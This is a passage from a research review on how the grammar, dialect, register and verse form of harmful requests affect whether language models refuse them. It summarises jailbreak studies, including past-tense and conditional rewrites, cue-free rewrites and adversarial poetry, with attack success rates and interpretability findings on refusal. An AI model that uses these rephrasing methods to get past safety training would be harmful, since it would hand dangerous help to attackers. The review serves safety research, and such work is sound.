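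Post-training data also contain an excess of imperatives, but any such count should be compared with how people write to chatbots, because users repeat themselves too. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from almost 8,000 people. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, and found that users settled on a small set of phrasings within a few sessions, then reused them for many tasks. Some repetition in safety data is therefore realistic, provided that the repeated phrasings are ones users write.

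These habits also make chat logs harder to use as a reference population. The most committed quarter of the users in the study produced 42% of the sessions. A random sample of sessions would therefore overrepresent their phrasings, and someone who writes in a less common dialect but rarely uses the chatbot would hardly appear.

### Triggering words in safety tests

The vocabulary of safety data may be as narrow as its grammar. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two English test sets of harmful requests. Many later test sets, including SORRY-Bench, build on them. Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the combined sets, leaving out function words and common instructions such as "write". Many of the listed phrases were what they call triggering cues, which openly signal harm, such as "commit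 identity theft" and "without getting caught". They identified these cues by judgement and did not report what share of requests contained one.

Golchin and Wetter measured duplication by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing every pair. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy elsewhere in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, against nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% at the same threshold. The comparison with mathematics problems is a little unfair to the safety sets, since two requests about the same crime can score as similar even if their wording differs. But AdvBench is still very repetitive, and only 207 of its requests were left after Golchin and Wetter removed near-copies for their own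 experiments.

They then used a language model to rewrite the requests without the cues while keeping the harmful aim, and sent both versions to ten models. They added a third test set, StrongREJECT, to check whether the result held for requests they had not used to develop the method. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Test set | Requests | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
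| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Every model was far less safe when the requests were rewritten. On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 82.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.4% to 79.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have replaced both, but such a large increase is hard to dismiss. Looser grading does not explain it. Replies to the original requests only had to be harmful to count as successes, while replies to the rewritten ones also had to be usable in practice. However, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the replies, so any weakness it had could have affected both steps.

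Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on triggering cues. However, their rewrites changed both the vocabulary and the framing of the requests, and a model may misjudge a request in an unfamiliar frame even if it does not rely on particular words. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

The inference from test data to training data is also indirect. Golchin and Wetter studied public test sets and argue that developers' private data probably have the same weakness, because rewrites designed around public data worked on every company's models. This is plausible, but the results would look the same if the private data were varied and the models had generalised badly from them.

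Whether the cues make the tests unrealistic depends on whose requests they are meant to represent. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves so openly. They cite research on deception and adversarial attacks, but did not count how people word harmful requests in chat logs. If many people do ask bluntly, AdvBench could represent them reasonably well while still representing careful attackers poorly.

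### Safety data written by models

Developers increasingly use models to write safety data, since a model can produce thousands of requests and refusals cheaply. This data may share the model's writing habits. Milička and colleagues measured these habits by giving 16 models the first 500 words of human-written texts to continue. They then compared each continuation's scores on Biber's dimensions with those of the original next passage.

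Most models' continuations differed from the human ones in the same ways. They were more informational (Dimension 1), less abstract (Dimension 5) and, most consistently, more explicit (Dimension 3), relying less on words like "here" and "now". The models came closer to matching how narrative the human texts were. If model-written requests have the same bias, they will spell out what a person might leave to context and sound less like conversation.

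Instruction-tuned models, the obvious choice for writing data on demand, were often further from human style than base models, which have only been pretrained. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall, with a shift about as large as the one between two halves of the same human text. Its instruction-tuned version failed badly on some texts, giving them all nearly the same scores whatever the style of the original.

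A developer cannot fix this by generating more examples, since a larger batch from the same model would have the same bias. Making the output more random did not consistently help either. Changing the system prompt had a large effect, however, so asking for particular styles or using several models may produce a wider range.

Model-written text also draws heavily on common sentence patterns. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, found that 76% of the templates in models' output also occurred in pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human writing. Later training, including on human preferences, did not remove these templates.

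None of this measures safety data directly. Milička and colleagues studied long continuations of mostly published prose, and the newest models they tested were GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. They mainly reported average shifts, which can hide a wide range of styles.

### Dialect and register in safety benchmarks

Developers could find gaps in the training data without counting anything if they tested refusal in many kinds of English, but most benchmarks do not allow this. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of safety and ten of general abilities, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. The safety benchmarks scored lowest on coverage of dialect and code-switching, which is mixing languages within a conversation or sentence. They averaged 0.44 on this criterion, and 18 of the 27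 scored zero because they tested only standard varieties.

The scores involve some judgement. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, agreement on this criterion was poor, with a kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The authors then tightened the definitions and applied them to all 37 benchmarks. A benchmark near the boundary could easily have received a different score, but probably few of the 18 that scored zero test dialects thoroughly.

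Only three safety benchmarks received full marks. Two come from Singapore and include Singlish, an English-based creole that also draws on Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. The third, CSRT, mixes languages within a single request, which raised attack success by 46.7% over English alone in the study that introduced it. The same study tested a defence that blocks text a language model predicts poorly. It blocked 97.9% of harmless code-switched requests, which would make it useless to people who normally write that way.

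IndoSafety is one of the few benchmarks in the review that vary register. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers considerably more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese. The difference between formal and colloquial Indonesian is a useful precedent for English because it involves a change of formality within one language, but the gap could be smaller in English, which has far more training data.

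Translation partly explains why so few benchmarks vary in register or dialect. MultiJail is a set of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages. The translations add languages but keep the original selection of requests, and translators usually produce standard written language. Collecting requests from native speakers costs more and introduces other imbalances. The 12,000 prompts gathered for the Arabic benchmark AraSafe came from 110 people in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors were from Egypt.

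The review contains little about dialects of English because Mustafa and Wu selected benchmarks mainly for their coverage of other languages. The two English-only safety benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and WildGuard, both scored zero for dialect. Only five of the 27 benchmarks systematically measured over-refusal, so most could not detect a model that refuses harmless requests in an unfamiliar dialect.

Developers group their headline test results in other ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 summarises results for harmful single requests, longer conversations and harmless requests, and compares results with and without the consumer site's system prompt. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes offline tests and jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. It is unclear from these summaries whether any requests were in AAE, legal prose or verse. OpenAI also retests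 new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This would catch a known weakness that returned, such as one involving verse, but not a weakness that no tester had tested for.

### Scoring a refusal dataset on Biber's dimensions

No published study appears to score a refusal dataset on Biber's dimensions, though a small one would be easy to miss. The software to do it exists. *Neurobiber* (2025) presents a fast program for extracting Biber-style features and lists three earlier tools, including the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger that Milička and colleagues used. The difficulty is choosing what to score and what to compare it with.

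Researchers would first need to separate the requests from the refusals, whose polite, explicit prose would otherwise affect the scores. Most requests are too short to score individually, so researchers would score them in batches. Each batch should come from a single source, because human-written, translated and model-written requests could differ from each other more than the whole dataset differs from ordinary prompts.

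The comparison also has to account for subject matter. Requests about fraud and bread differ in vocabulary, and perhaps in grammar, even if the same person writes both in the same style. Researchers could match each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, such as a question about how banks detect fraud. They could also compare only the wording around the task, which is already marked separately in Zhu and colleagues' data for more than 200,000 chatbot sessions.

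When a model writes the requests, the prompt used to generate them also matters. Nieth and colleagues recommend generating text with several versions of a prompt that differ in order, tone and formality, to check that a result does not depend on any one version. Researchers studying safety data could do the same, and would also learn how far a developer can widen the range of registers by changing only the prompt.

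## Rewriting requests in different grammar

Counting the sentence types in a training dataset shows which ones are rare, but not whether a model refuses less reliably when a request uses them. Researchers can test that by rewriting harmful requests so that the grammar changes but the subject and most of the vocabulary stay the same. The results are also relevant to register, because conversation contains many questions and formal prose often turns verbs into nouns.

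### The past-tense study

Refusal training sometimes fails to carry over even between questions and instructions. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported that models safety-tuned on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models safety-tuned on harmful instructions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found the opposite gap in finished models, which refused instructions but answered questions. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt drew a harmful reply. They also repeated the test in the future tense. The table gives some of the attack success rates (ASRs), with GPT-4 as the judge.

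| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Repetition explains only part of the increase, since a single past-tense question to GPT-4o succeeded for 57% of the requests. The choice of judge also affected the results. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 65%, still a large rise from 1%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

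The o1 models reason at length before they answer, but they could still be led to answer harmful requests put in the past tense. Summaries of their reasoning often mentioned that a request could be harmful, but the models then answered because the question was about history. Some of the replies counted as successes were of little use to an attacker, such as general information about how to write an article when the original request was for the article itself. The past tense also got more requests through a separate filter that OpenAI ran on these models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

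Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the gap exists mainly because the refusal training examples contained few past-tense requests. To test whether adding some would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the past-tense ASR fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, over-refusal was 6%, but the ASR was still 24%.

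This shows that a developer can close the gap with data, but it doesn't prove that missing data caused the gap. A model can learn almost any pattern of refusal from suitable examples, including patterns it previously lacked for some other reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggest that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent than questions about the future. That would be a judgement about meaning, and often a reasonable one, because many people who ask how something was done are curious about history.

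Most of the original requests were instructions, and the rewrites were questions in the past tense. The larger effect could have come from either the question form or the tense.

### Eight grammatical forms

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes and tested several others. They started with the same 100 harmful requests and added JailbreakBench's 100 harmless ones, which are on related subjects and can sound harmful. All 200 were imperatives, or commands. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each one in seven other forms, then checked the grammar by hand.

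They sent the harmful requests to 16 open models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and measured ASR@10, the success rate over ten attempts. Every model was most vulnerable to the conditional, which asks what someone would do in a hypothetical situation. The increase in ASR@10 over the imperative ranged from 15 percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to 71 points in the eight-billion-parameter Apertus. Larger models were not reliably safer. In three of the families, the increase was bigger in the larger model, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' prediction that scale alone would not close such gaps.

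More detailed figures are available for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a smaller model whose internals the team studied. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests the model answered and how many of the 100 harmless ones it refused, with one reply per request. The examples about bread are invented.

| Form | Example | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Explain how to keep bread fresh." | 0 | 25 |
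| Declarative | "I want to know how to keep bread fresh." | 2 | 30 |
| Conditional | "If someone wanted fresh bread all week, how would they keep it?" | 24 | 8 |
| Nominalised | "What are the methods for the preservation of bread?" | 21 | 13 |
| Present question | "How do people keep bread fresh?" | 11 | 16 |
| Past question | "How did people keep bread fresh?" | 17 | 17 |
| Future question | "How will people keep bread fresh?" | 12 | 16 |
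| Passive question | "How is bread kept fresh?" | 10 | 8 |

Rephrasing instructions as present-tense questions led this model to answer 11 harmful requests, and past-tense questions led it to answer 17. The future tense added almost nothing. In this model at least, about two thirds of the past-tense effect came from phrasing the request as a question.

The model answered more harmful conditionals than harmful imperatives, but it also refused far fewer harmless conditionals than harmless imperatives. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 75 points for imperatives, 68 for conditionals and 82 for passive questions. So the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well in conditionals and passive questions, but it refused both kinds less often than in imperatives. Someone who phrases borderline questions as instructions would face more unnecessary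 refusals than someone who asks the same things hypothetically.

These harmless requests are deliberately close to harmful ones. By contrast, when Klerings and colleagues gave three larger models 60 everyday instructions phrased as imperatives, the models refused at most 1% of them.

The headline figures measure success over ten attempts, so they look worse than results from most single conversations would. For the small Gemma model, switching from imperatives to conditionals raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 24 points when the model gave one reply and by 60 points over ten attempts. The larger figure applies mainly to a persistent attacker.

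WildGuard, the safety classifier Klerings and colleagues used to judge replies, is unlikely to have created the effect. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 91.7% of 120 replies. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labeled a reply as a refusal when the human labeled it as compliance, so its errors mostly undercounted compliance.

The eight versions may not all make the same request. An instruction to write a defamatory article is a request for the article, but a conditional version could be read as a request for advice on writing one. A model that declines the first and gives general advice for the second might be responding to meaning as well as grammar. Conditionals were worst in all 16 models, which is too consistent to be luck, but every model received the same rewrites from the same program. If its conditionals tended to soften the requests, all 16 would have been affected.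 The study also covers only English and 100 harmful requests, and none of the 16 models was commercial.

### Imperatives in post-training data

Klerings and colleagues next looked for a cause in the post-training datasets, which the developers of Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3 publish. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt. Between 59% and 87% of these sentences were imperatives, depending on the dataset and the stage of training, and the rest were questions. Between 96% and 97% were in the active voice.

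These shares are uneven, but the team did not compare them with real conversations, where instructions may be just as common and the passive just as rare.

The counts also only roughly match the pattern of refusals. Imperatives are the most common form, and the small Gemma model refused every harmful one. But passives are much rarer than questions, and the same model handled passive questions about as well as active ones. Nobody counted conditionals, where refusal was weakest, though they are presumably rare too.

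The safety data for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 balanced instructions and questions more evenly than the rest of their post-training data, but both model families refused some grammatical forms much less reliably than others. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the imperatives in the rest of the data outweighed the safety examples. If so, a developer who checked only the safety data could miss the problem.

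The researchers tested released checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 and found the gap already present after supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with an origin in post-training or earlier. Preference training and reinforcement learning then widened the gap for some forms and narrowed it for others, with no clear trend.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might answer a harmful request phrased as a conditional because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but does not refuse. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, using only the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text.

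Klerings and colleagues used a particularly simple probe. They averaged a model's activations for harmful imperatives and for harmless ones, then assigned each new request to whichever average its activations were closer to. They tested the probe on a held-out 30% of the requests, in all eight forms. It was right about 70% of the time, and its accuracy varied little between forms, while the attack success rate varied greatly. They conclude that the models' internal representation of harm is stable and that something else must be interfering with refusal.

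The probe's accuracy of 70% is modest, given that guessing would score 50%, though this is partly because the harmless requests are unusually hard to tell from the harmful ones. A probe this weak could fail to detect that the model represents harm less clearly in conditional requests, even if the difference matters for refusal.

There is also some doubt about what probes detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful requests were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data, but that simple classifiers based on word counts were nearly as accurate. On other collections of harmful requests, the probes missed more than half, and sometimes nearly all. When the team replaced the harmful content of requests with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged most of the requests as harmful. When the team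 reworded these harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had been treating a style of instruction as a sign of harm.

The probe in *Mood Matters* could not have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their grammar, because all of its training examples were imperatives. But it could have relied on vocabulary. The rewrites keep many of the original words, so a probe that only detected suspicious words would also have been about equally accurate across the eight forms.

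More careful comparisons suggest that probes detect something beyond words, but not always much. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful prompts and harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The probes scored harmful prompts above harmless ones more often than the best classifier that saw only the text, by 15 to 20 percentage points. On a second collection the advantage ranged from 3 to 20 points, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Running a text-only classifier on the eight grammatical forms would help show how much of the 70% comes from vocabulary.

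Other experiments better support the idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared activations at two points, the end of the user's request and the end of the whole input, which includes a few formatting markers after the request. At the first point, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests, so the information about harm was present. By the second point, they resembled activations for harmless requests that the model accepted.

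The researchers then gave a model harmless requests and asked it whether each could cause harm. Its answer changed from no to yes when they shifted its activations towards those typical of harmful requests, but generally stayed no when they shifted them towards those typical of refusal, even though the second shift could make it refuse the original request. A model can therefore refuse something without treating it as harmful. Aziz and colleagues' results for low-resource languages are similar in that harmful requests remained distinguishable from harmless ones but often failed to trigger a refusal.

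Klerings and colleagues also tested existing defences. One, called circuit breakers, trains a model to produce incoherent activations whenever it represents something harmful. It should work whatever the grammar, but only harmful imperatives triggered it reliably, and other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. That suggests that grammar affects how a model processes harm, even if a simple probe does not detect the difference. A second defence, which trains models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer, narrowed the gap between the imperative and the weakest form only from 25 to 19 points in Gemma 2 9B.

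### The refusal direction and the "imperative" feature

If a model recognises harm in a conditional but answers anyway, the next step is to find what influences refusal itself. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made this easier to study by identifying a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. It used the kind of comparison that Aziz and colleagues later applied to many languages. Strengthening this direction made the models refuse even harmless instructions, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues caution that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it might be something like harm or danger.

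A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), examined several kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests, and found that each had its own direction. Many of these directions were quite different, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, raising refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. Treating refusal as one adjustable signal is therefore a reasonable simplification for a study of how often models refuse.

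Researchers can look for the signal's causes earlier in the model's processing with a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Another language model usually labels each feature based on texts that activate it, so the labels are only rough guides.

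*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short preliminary project, used this approach on three harmless prompts about hugging, bacteria and payment from a client. It searched for the early features that would most increase the refusal signal in the small Gemma model. The top features were about kinds of harm, including sexual content for the hugging prompt, infectious disease for the bacteria prompt and scams for the payment prompt. Artificially activating these features made the model refuse and give matching reasons.

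Klerings and colleagues adapted this method to look for features related to grammar. They used harmful requests phrased as conditionals that the model had answered, and kept only features whose activity differed between imperatives and conditionals. From the most influential of these, they chose some whose labels mentioned grammar or phrasing, and concentrated on one labelled as representing imperative verbs and commands.

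Increasing this feature's activity turned all 97 harmful replies to the seven non-imperative forms into refusals. It also made the model refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form. Reducing the feature's activity had a weaker effect. Of 100 harmful imperatives that the model had refused, 23 now received a harmless reply and 8 received a harmful one. The team found features with similar effects in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

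As a control, the researchers increased the activity of three features chosen at random. This turned an average of about 18% of the harmful replies into refusals, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. The imperative feature's 100% is much higher, but the comparison favors that feature because the researchers had selected it partly for its strong influence on the refusal signal. A better comparison would use features that influence refusal just as strongly but have no connection with grammar. The earlier project found several such features, which were about harm. The new results therefore show that a feature sensitive to grammar can affect refusal, but not that grammar matters more than other influences.

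It is also uncertain whether the feature represents grammar. Other features that produced refusals had labels such as phrases starting with "how to", which is common in questions as well as commands, and the ones in Qwen and Llama were about instructions or guidance. All of these features might represent a user's wish to be told how to do something, which is part of the request's meaning. Giving weight to that wish is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who wants instructions is more likely to act on the answer than someone who wants a description.

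Klerings and colleagues describe the grammatical signal as necessary but not sufficient for refusal, but their figures don't support calling it necessary. The small Gemma model refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals, and it still refused most harmful imperatives when the researchers reduced the imperative feature. A better description is that several signals add up. Evidence of harm makes refusal much more likely, phrasing the request as an instruction adds to that, and wording can decide whether the model refuses a request near the threshold. This also fits the finding that the model refused more borderline harmless requests when they were imperatives.

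### Retraining with varied grammar

Klerings and colleagues tested the training data in the most direct way, by changing it. They fine-tuned three versions of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet had refusal training, on a tenth of Tulu 3's supervised data. The data for one version had no safety examples. For the other two, 1% of the data was safety examples, all written as imperatives for one version and rewritten in varied forms for the other. The table gives ASR@10 for each version.

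| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Imperative examples | Varied examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Training on safety examples in the imperative eliminated harmful replies to imperatives but barely reduced harmful replies to conditionals. When the examples varied in grammar, the attack success rate (ASR@10) on conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, and results for all the other kinds of question improved too. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. The rest of the training data was the same in each case, so these results are good evidence that the grammar of safety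 data affects which phrasings a model refuses.

This result is slightly at odds with the explanation for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, in which imperatives elsewhere in the data overwhelm more balanced safety examples. Here the rest of the data was still mostly imperative, but varied safety examples worked well. This may be because the new examples covered all eight forms, whereas examples balanced between instructions and questions could still leave out conditionals.

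Training on the varied dataset also raised ASR@10 on imperatives from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the dataset had fewer safety examples in the imperative, and because the many harmless imperatives in its other data encouraged the model to follow instructions. They expect the effect might shrink with more training data. They report that the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 8%, but this applies only to conditionals. The worst rate across all eight forms fell from 85% to 23%.

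For average performance, the trade could even be a bad one. Suppose that harmful requests which are not imperatives are spread evenly over the other seven forms. The average ASR@10 for those forms was about 47% with imperative safety examples and 10% with varied ones. If *q* is the share of harmful requests that are imperatives, the averages for the two models are

imperative examples: 0% × *q* + 47% × (1 − *q*),

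varied examples: 23% × *q* + 10% × (1 − *q*).

The two are equal when *q* is about 62%. If imperatives make up a larger share of harmful requests, as they do in most of the training data the team counted, the model trained on varied examples would answer more of those requests on average. It would still be much harder to exploit for an attacker who looks for the weakest form. Adding varied examples to the imperative ones, instead of replacing them, could probably give both benefits, but the team did not test this.

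The claim about cause has a more basic problem. In the first column of the table, where the model had seen no safety examples, it already answered 90% of harmful conditionals and 38% of harmful imperatives. Safety data cannot have created that 52-point gap. It may come from pretraining, from the ordinary fine-tuning data, or from the rewrites themselves, if conditionals are easier to answer in a way that the judge counts as harmful. Adding imperative safety examples widened the gap to 85 points, because they greatly reduced harmful answers to imperatives but barely changed those to conditionals.

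The test may also overstate how well the varied examples work, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote both those training examples and the test requests, with the same set of forms and similar instructions. The underlying requests were different, but the retrained model had been trained on conditionals written in the same manner as those in the test. Conditionals written by people or by another program would be a harder test. The results also come from one model and a short training run that updated only a small set of added weights.

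The published comparison of the retrained models does not include over-refusal. It probably increased, because the varied examples taught the model to refuse in forms where it had previously answered almost everything. In the past-tense study, the mixture that removed all the harmful answers also made the model refuse about seven times as many borderline harmless requests. Other attempts to retrain models on more varied language have raised similar concerns. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes a related risk in models that handle both images and text, where an opening word such as "What" or "Share" can become a cue for answering or refusing. Training data that includes refusals in a new grammatical form therefore also needs harmless requests in that form.

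## Rewriting requests as verse and other literary forms

The grammatical rewrites kept most of each request's words. A poem making the same request is usually longer, with different words and more imagery, so it is probably much further from typical safety data. But when a model answers the poem, it is harder to tell which of these changes was responsible. Much of the evidence on literary forms comes from Icaro Lab, an Italian group linked to DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome.

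### The same requests in prose and verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests into English verse. The requests came from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of harm equally. They sent the prose and verse versions of each request once to each of 25 models, and counted a reply as harmful if at least two of three judge models labelled it so. In the January 2026 revision, the models gave harmful replies to an average of 8.08% of the prose requests and 43.07% of the verse ones.

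The rate rose for every kind of harm. The increase was largest for requests that would violate someone's privacy (from 8.07% to 52.78%) and smallest for requests for sexual content (from 11.90% to 36.54%). A weakness this broad probably does not come from model developers failing to prohibit certain harms. In AILuminate's own tests, specialised jailbreaks raised the ASR on its requests from 20.11% to 39.93%. The scoring was different, so the two increases are not directly comparable, but the effect of verse seems to be at least in the same range as that of prompts designed to defeat refusal.

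Few of the 25 models were close to the average for verse. Twelve had an ASR above 55%, seven were below 10%, and only six were in between. Much of this variation was between developers.

| Developer | Models tested | Prose | Verse | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62.15 |
| Google | 3 | 8.86% | 65.76% | 56.91 |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.32% | 62.20% | 55.87 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.89% | 70.65% | 48.76 |
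| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.05% | 52.20% | 46.15 |
| Meta | 2 | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38.19 |
| xAI | 2 | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23.11 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.76% | 8.71% | 6.95 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3.12 |

Results for prose were a poor guide to results for verse. Qwen's models complied with the original harmful requests less often than xAI's, but nearly twice as often when the requests were rewritten as verse. An ordinary safety benchmark would not have shown this to someone choosing between them.

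### Why developers differ

A developer's average depends on which of its models the researchers included. Two of OpenAI's five were open-weight, and one of these, gpt-oss-20b, had an ASR of 23.26% for verse. The three GPT-5 models averaged 3.8%, which is lower than Anthropic's figure.

Bisconti and colleagues found that the developer predicted a model's vulnerability better than its size did. They also suggest that smaller models resist verse better than larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they cannot identify the request in a poem. The GPT-5 series fits this pattern, with rates of 6.14% for the full model, 3.73% for mini and 1.47% for nano, but other families do not. The larger gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 8.94%, far below that of the smaller gpt-oss model, and Qwen3 Max did better than the much smaller Qwen3 32B.

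The differences may arise because some developers have more varied safety data, perhaps including verse, but outsiders cannot check this. Another possible reason is that some companies run safety classifiers around their models, which the researchers left at the default settings. People can run the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b without OpenAI's own safeguards, and its rate for verse was still slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.69%. Training alone therefore seems able to produce refusal that mostly carries over to machine-written verse.

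The study included no harmless poems, so a model could also get a low attack success rate by refusing verse in general. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse. It may have recognised the harm in the poems unusually well, or it may refuse unfamiliar kinds of request more often. None of Icaro Lab's later studies of literary forms measured over-refusal either.

A "safe" reply was not necessarily a refusal. One of the paper's examples comments on a poem's imagery in general terms, which a model could do even if it had missed the request. Wei and colleagues would call that confusion rather than successful refusal. The published rates do not separate confused replies from refusals.

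### Why "universal" overstates the result

The paper's title calls verse a universal jailbreak. In a later study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) define a universal attack as one that has a non-trivial success rate in every family of models tested, without changes for each model. The word is defensible by that definition if the 5.24% success rate on Anthropic's models counts as non-trivial. But verse does not work on every model, though most readers would take "universal" to mean that it does.

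Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 27 harmful replies to the 1,200 prose requests and only about 7 to the verse versions. GPT-5 nano's count rose from about 10 to about 18, which could be chance. On average, verse raised the success rate about fivefold. The 18-fold increase cited in the abstract occurred only in Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%.

The study also covered a narrow range of verse. One model wrote all 1,200 poems in English, using a few of the team's own poems as examples of style. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, points out that the study did not vary metre, rhyme or line breaks separately, so its results don't show which properties of verse mattered. He recommends testing Portuguese, which has more flexible grammar than English and strong traditions of improvised and sung verse. He ran no tests himself, and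 it is unclear whether these differences would make the effect stronger or weaker.

### The hand-written poems

The study's best-known figure, an attack success rate (ASR) of 62%, comes from a separate set of 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand in English and Italian. They used the poems to ask for help with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, and AI systems escaping human control. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful replies to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano gave none.

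This figure has no baseline, because the paper does not report results for the same 20 requests in prose. The 8.08% for AILuminate cannot serve as the baseline, since those requests are about different subjects. The subject clearly matters, because individual poems succeeded on 24% to 84% of the models. A caption also calls the poems the "Top 20", which suggests the team may have picked the most effective from a larger set.

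Some models did much worse on these poems than on the machine-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful replies to 45% of them, compared with 9.69% of the machine-written poems, and gpt-oss-120b did so for 50%, compared with 8.94%. People may write more effective poems than DeepSeek-R1 does, or the models may answer these particular requests more readily in any form. The rates are also imprecise because there were only 20 poems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's nine harmful replies are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 66%.

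A follow-up by the same lab, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026), gives some idea of how often a model might answer such requests in prose. It tested 20 pairs of poems and prose requests on Qwen3-14B, an open model, and had people label the replies. The pairs covered the same four subjects as the earlier study, although the paper does not say whether the poems were the same. The model gave harmful replies to 7 of the 20 poems and 6 of the 20 prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect of verse, but if a model already answers 30% of such requests in prose, a high rate in verse is less surprising.

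### Stories, theology and official prose

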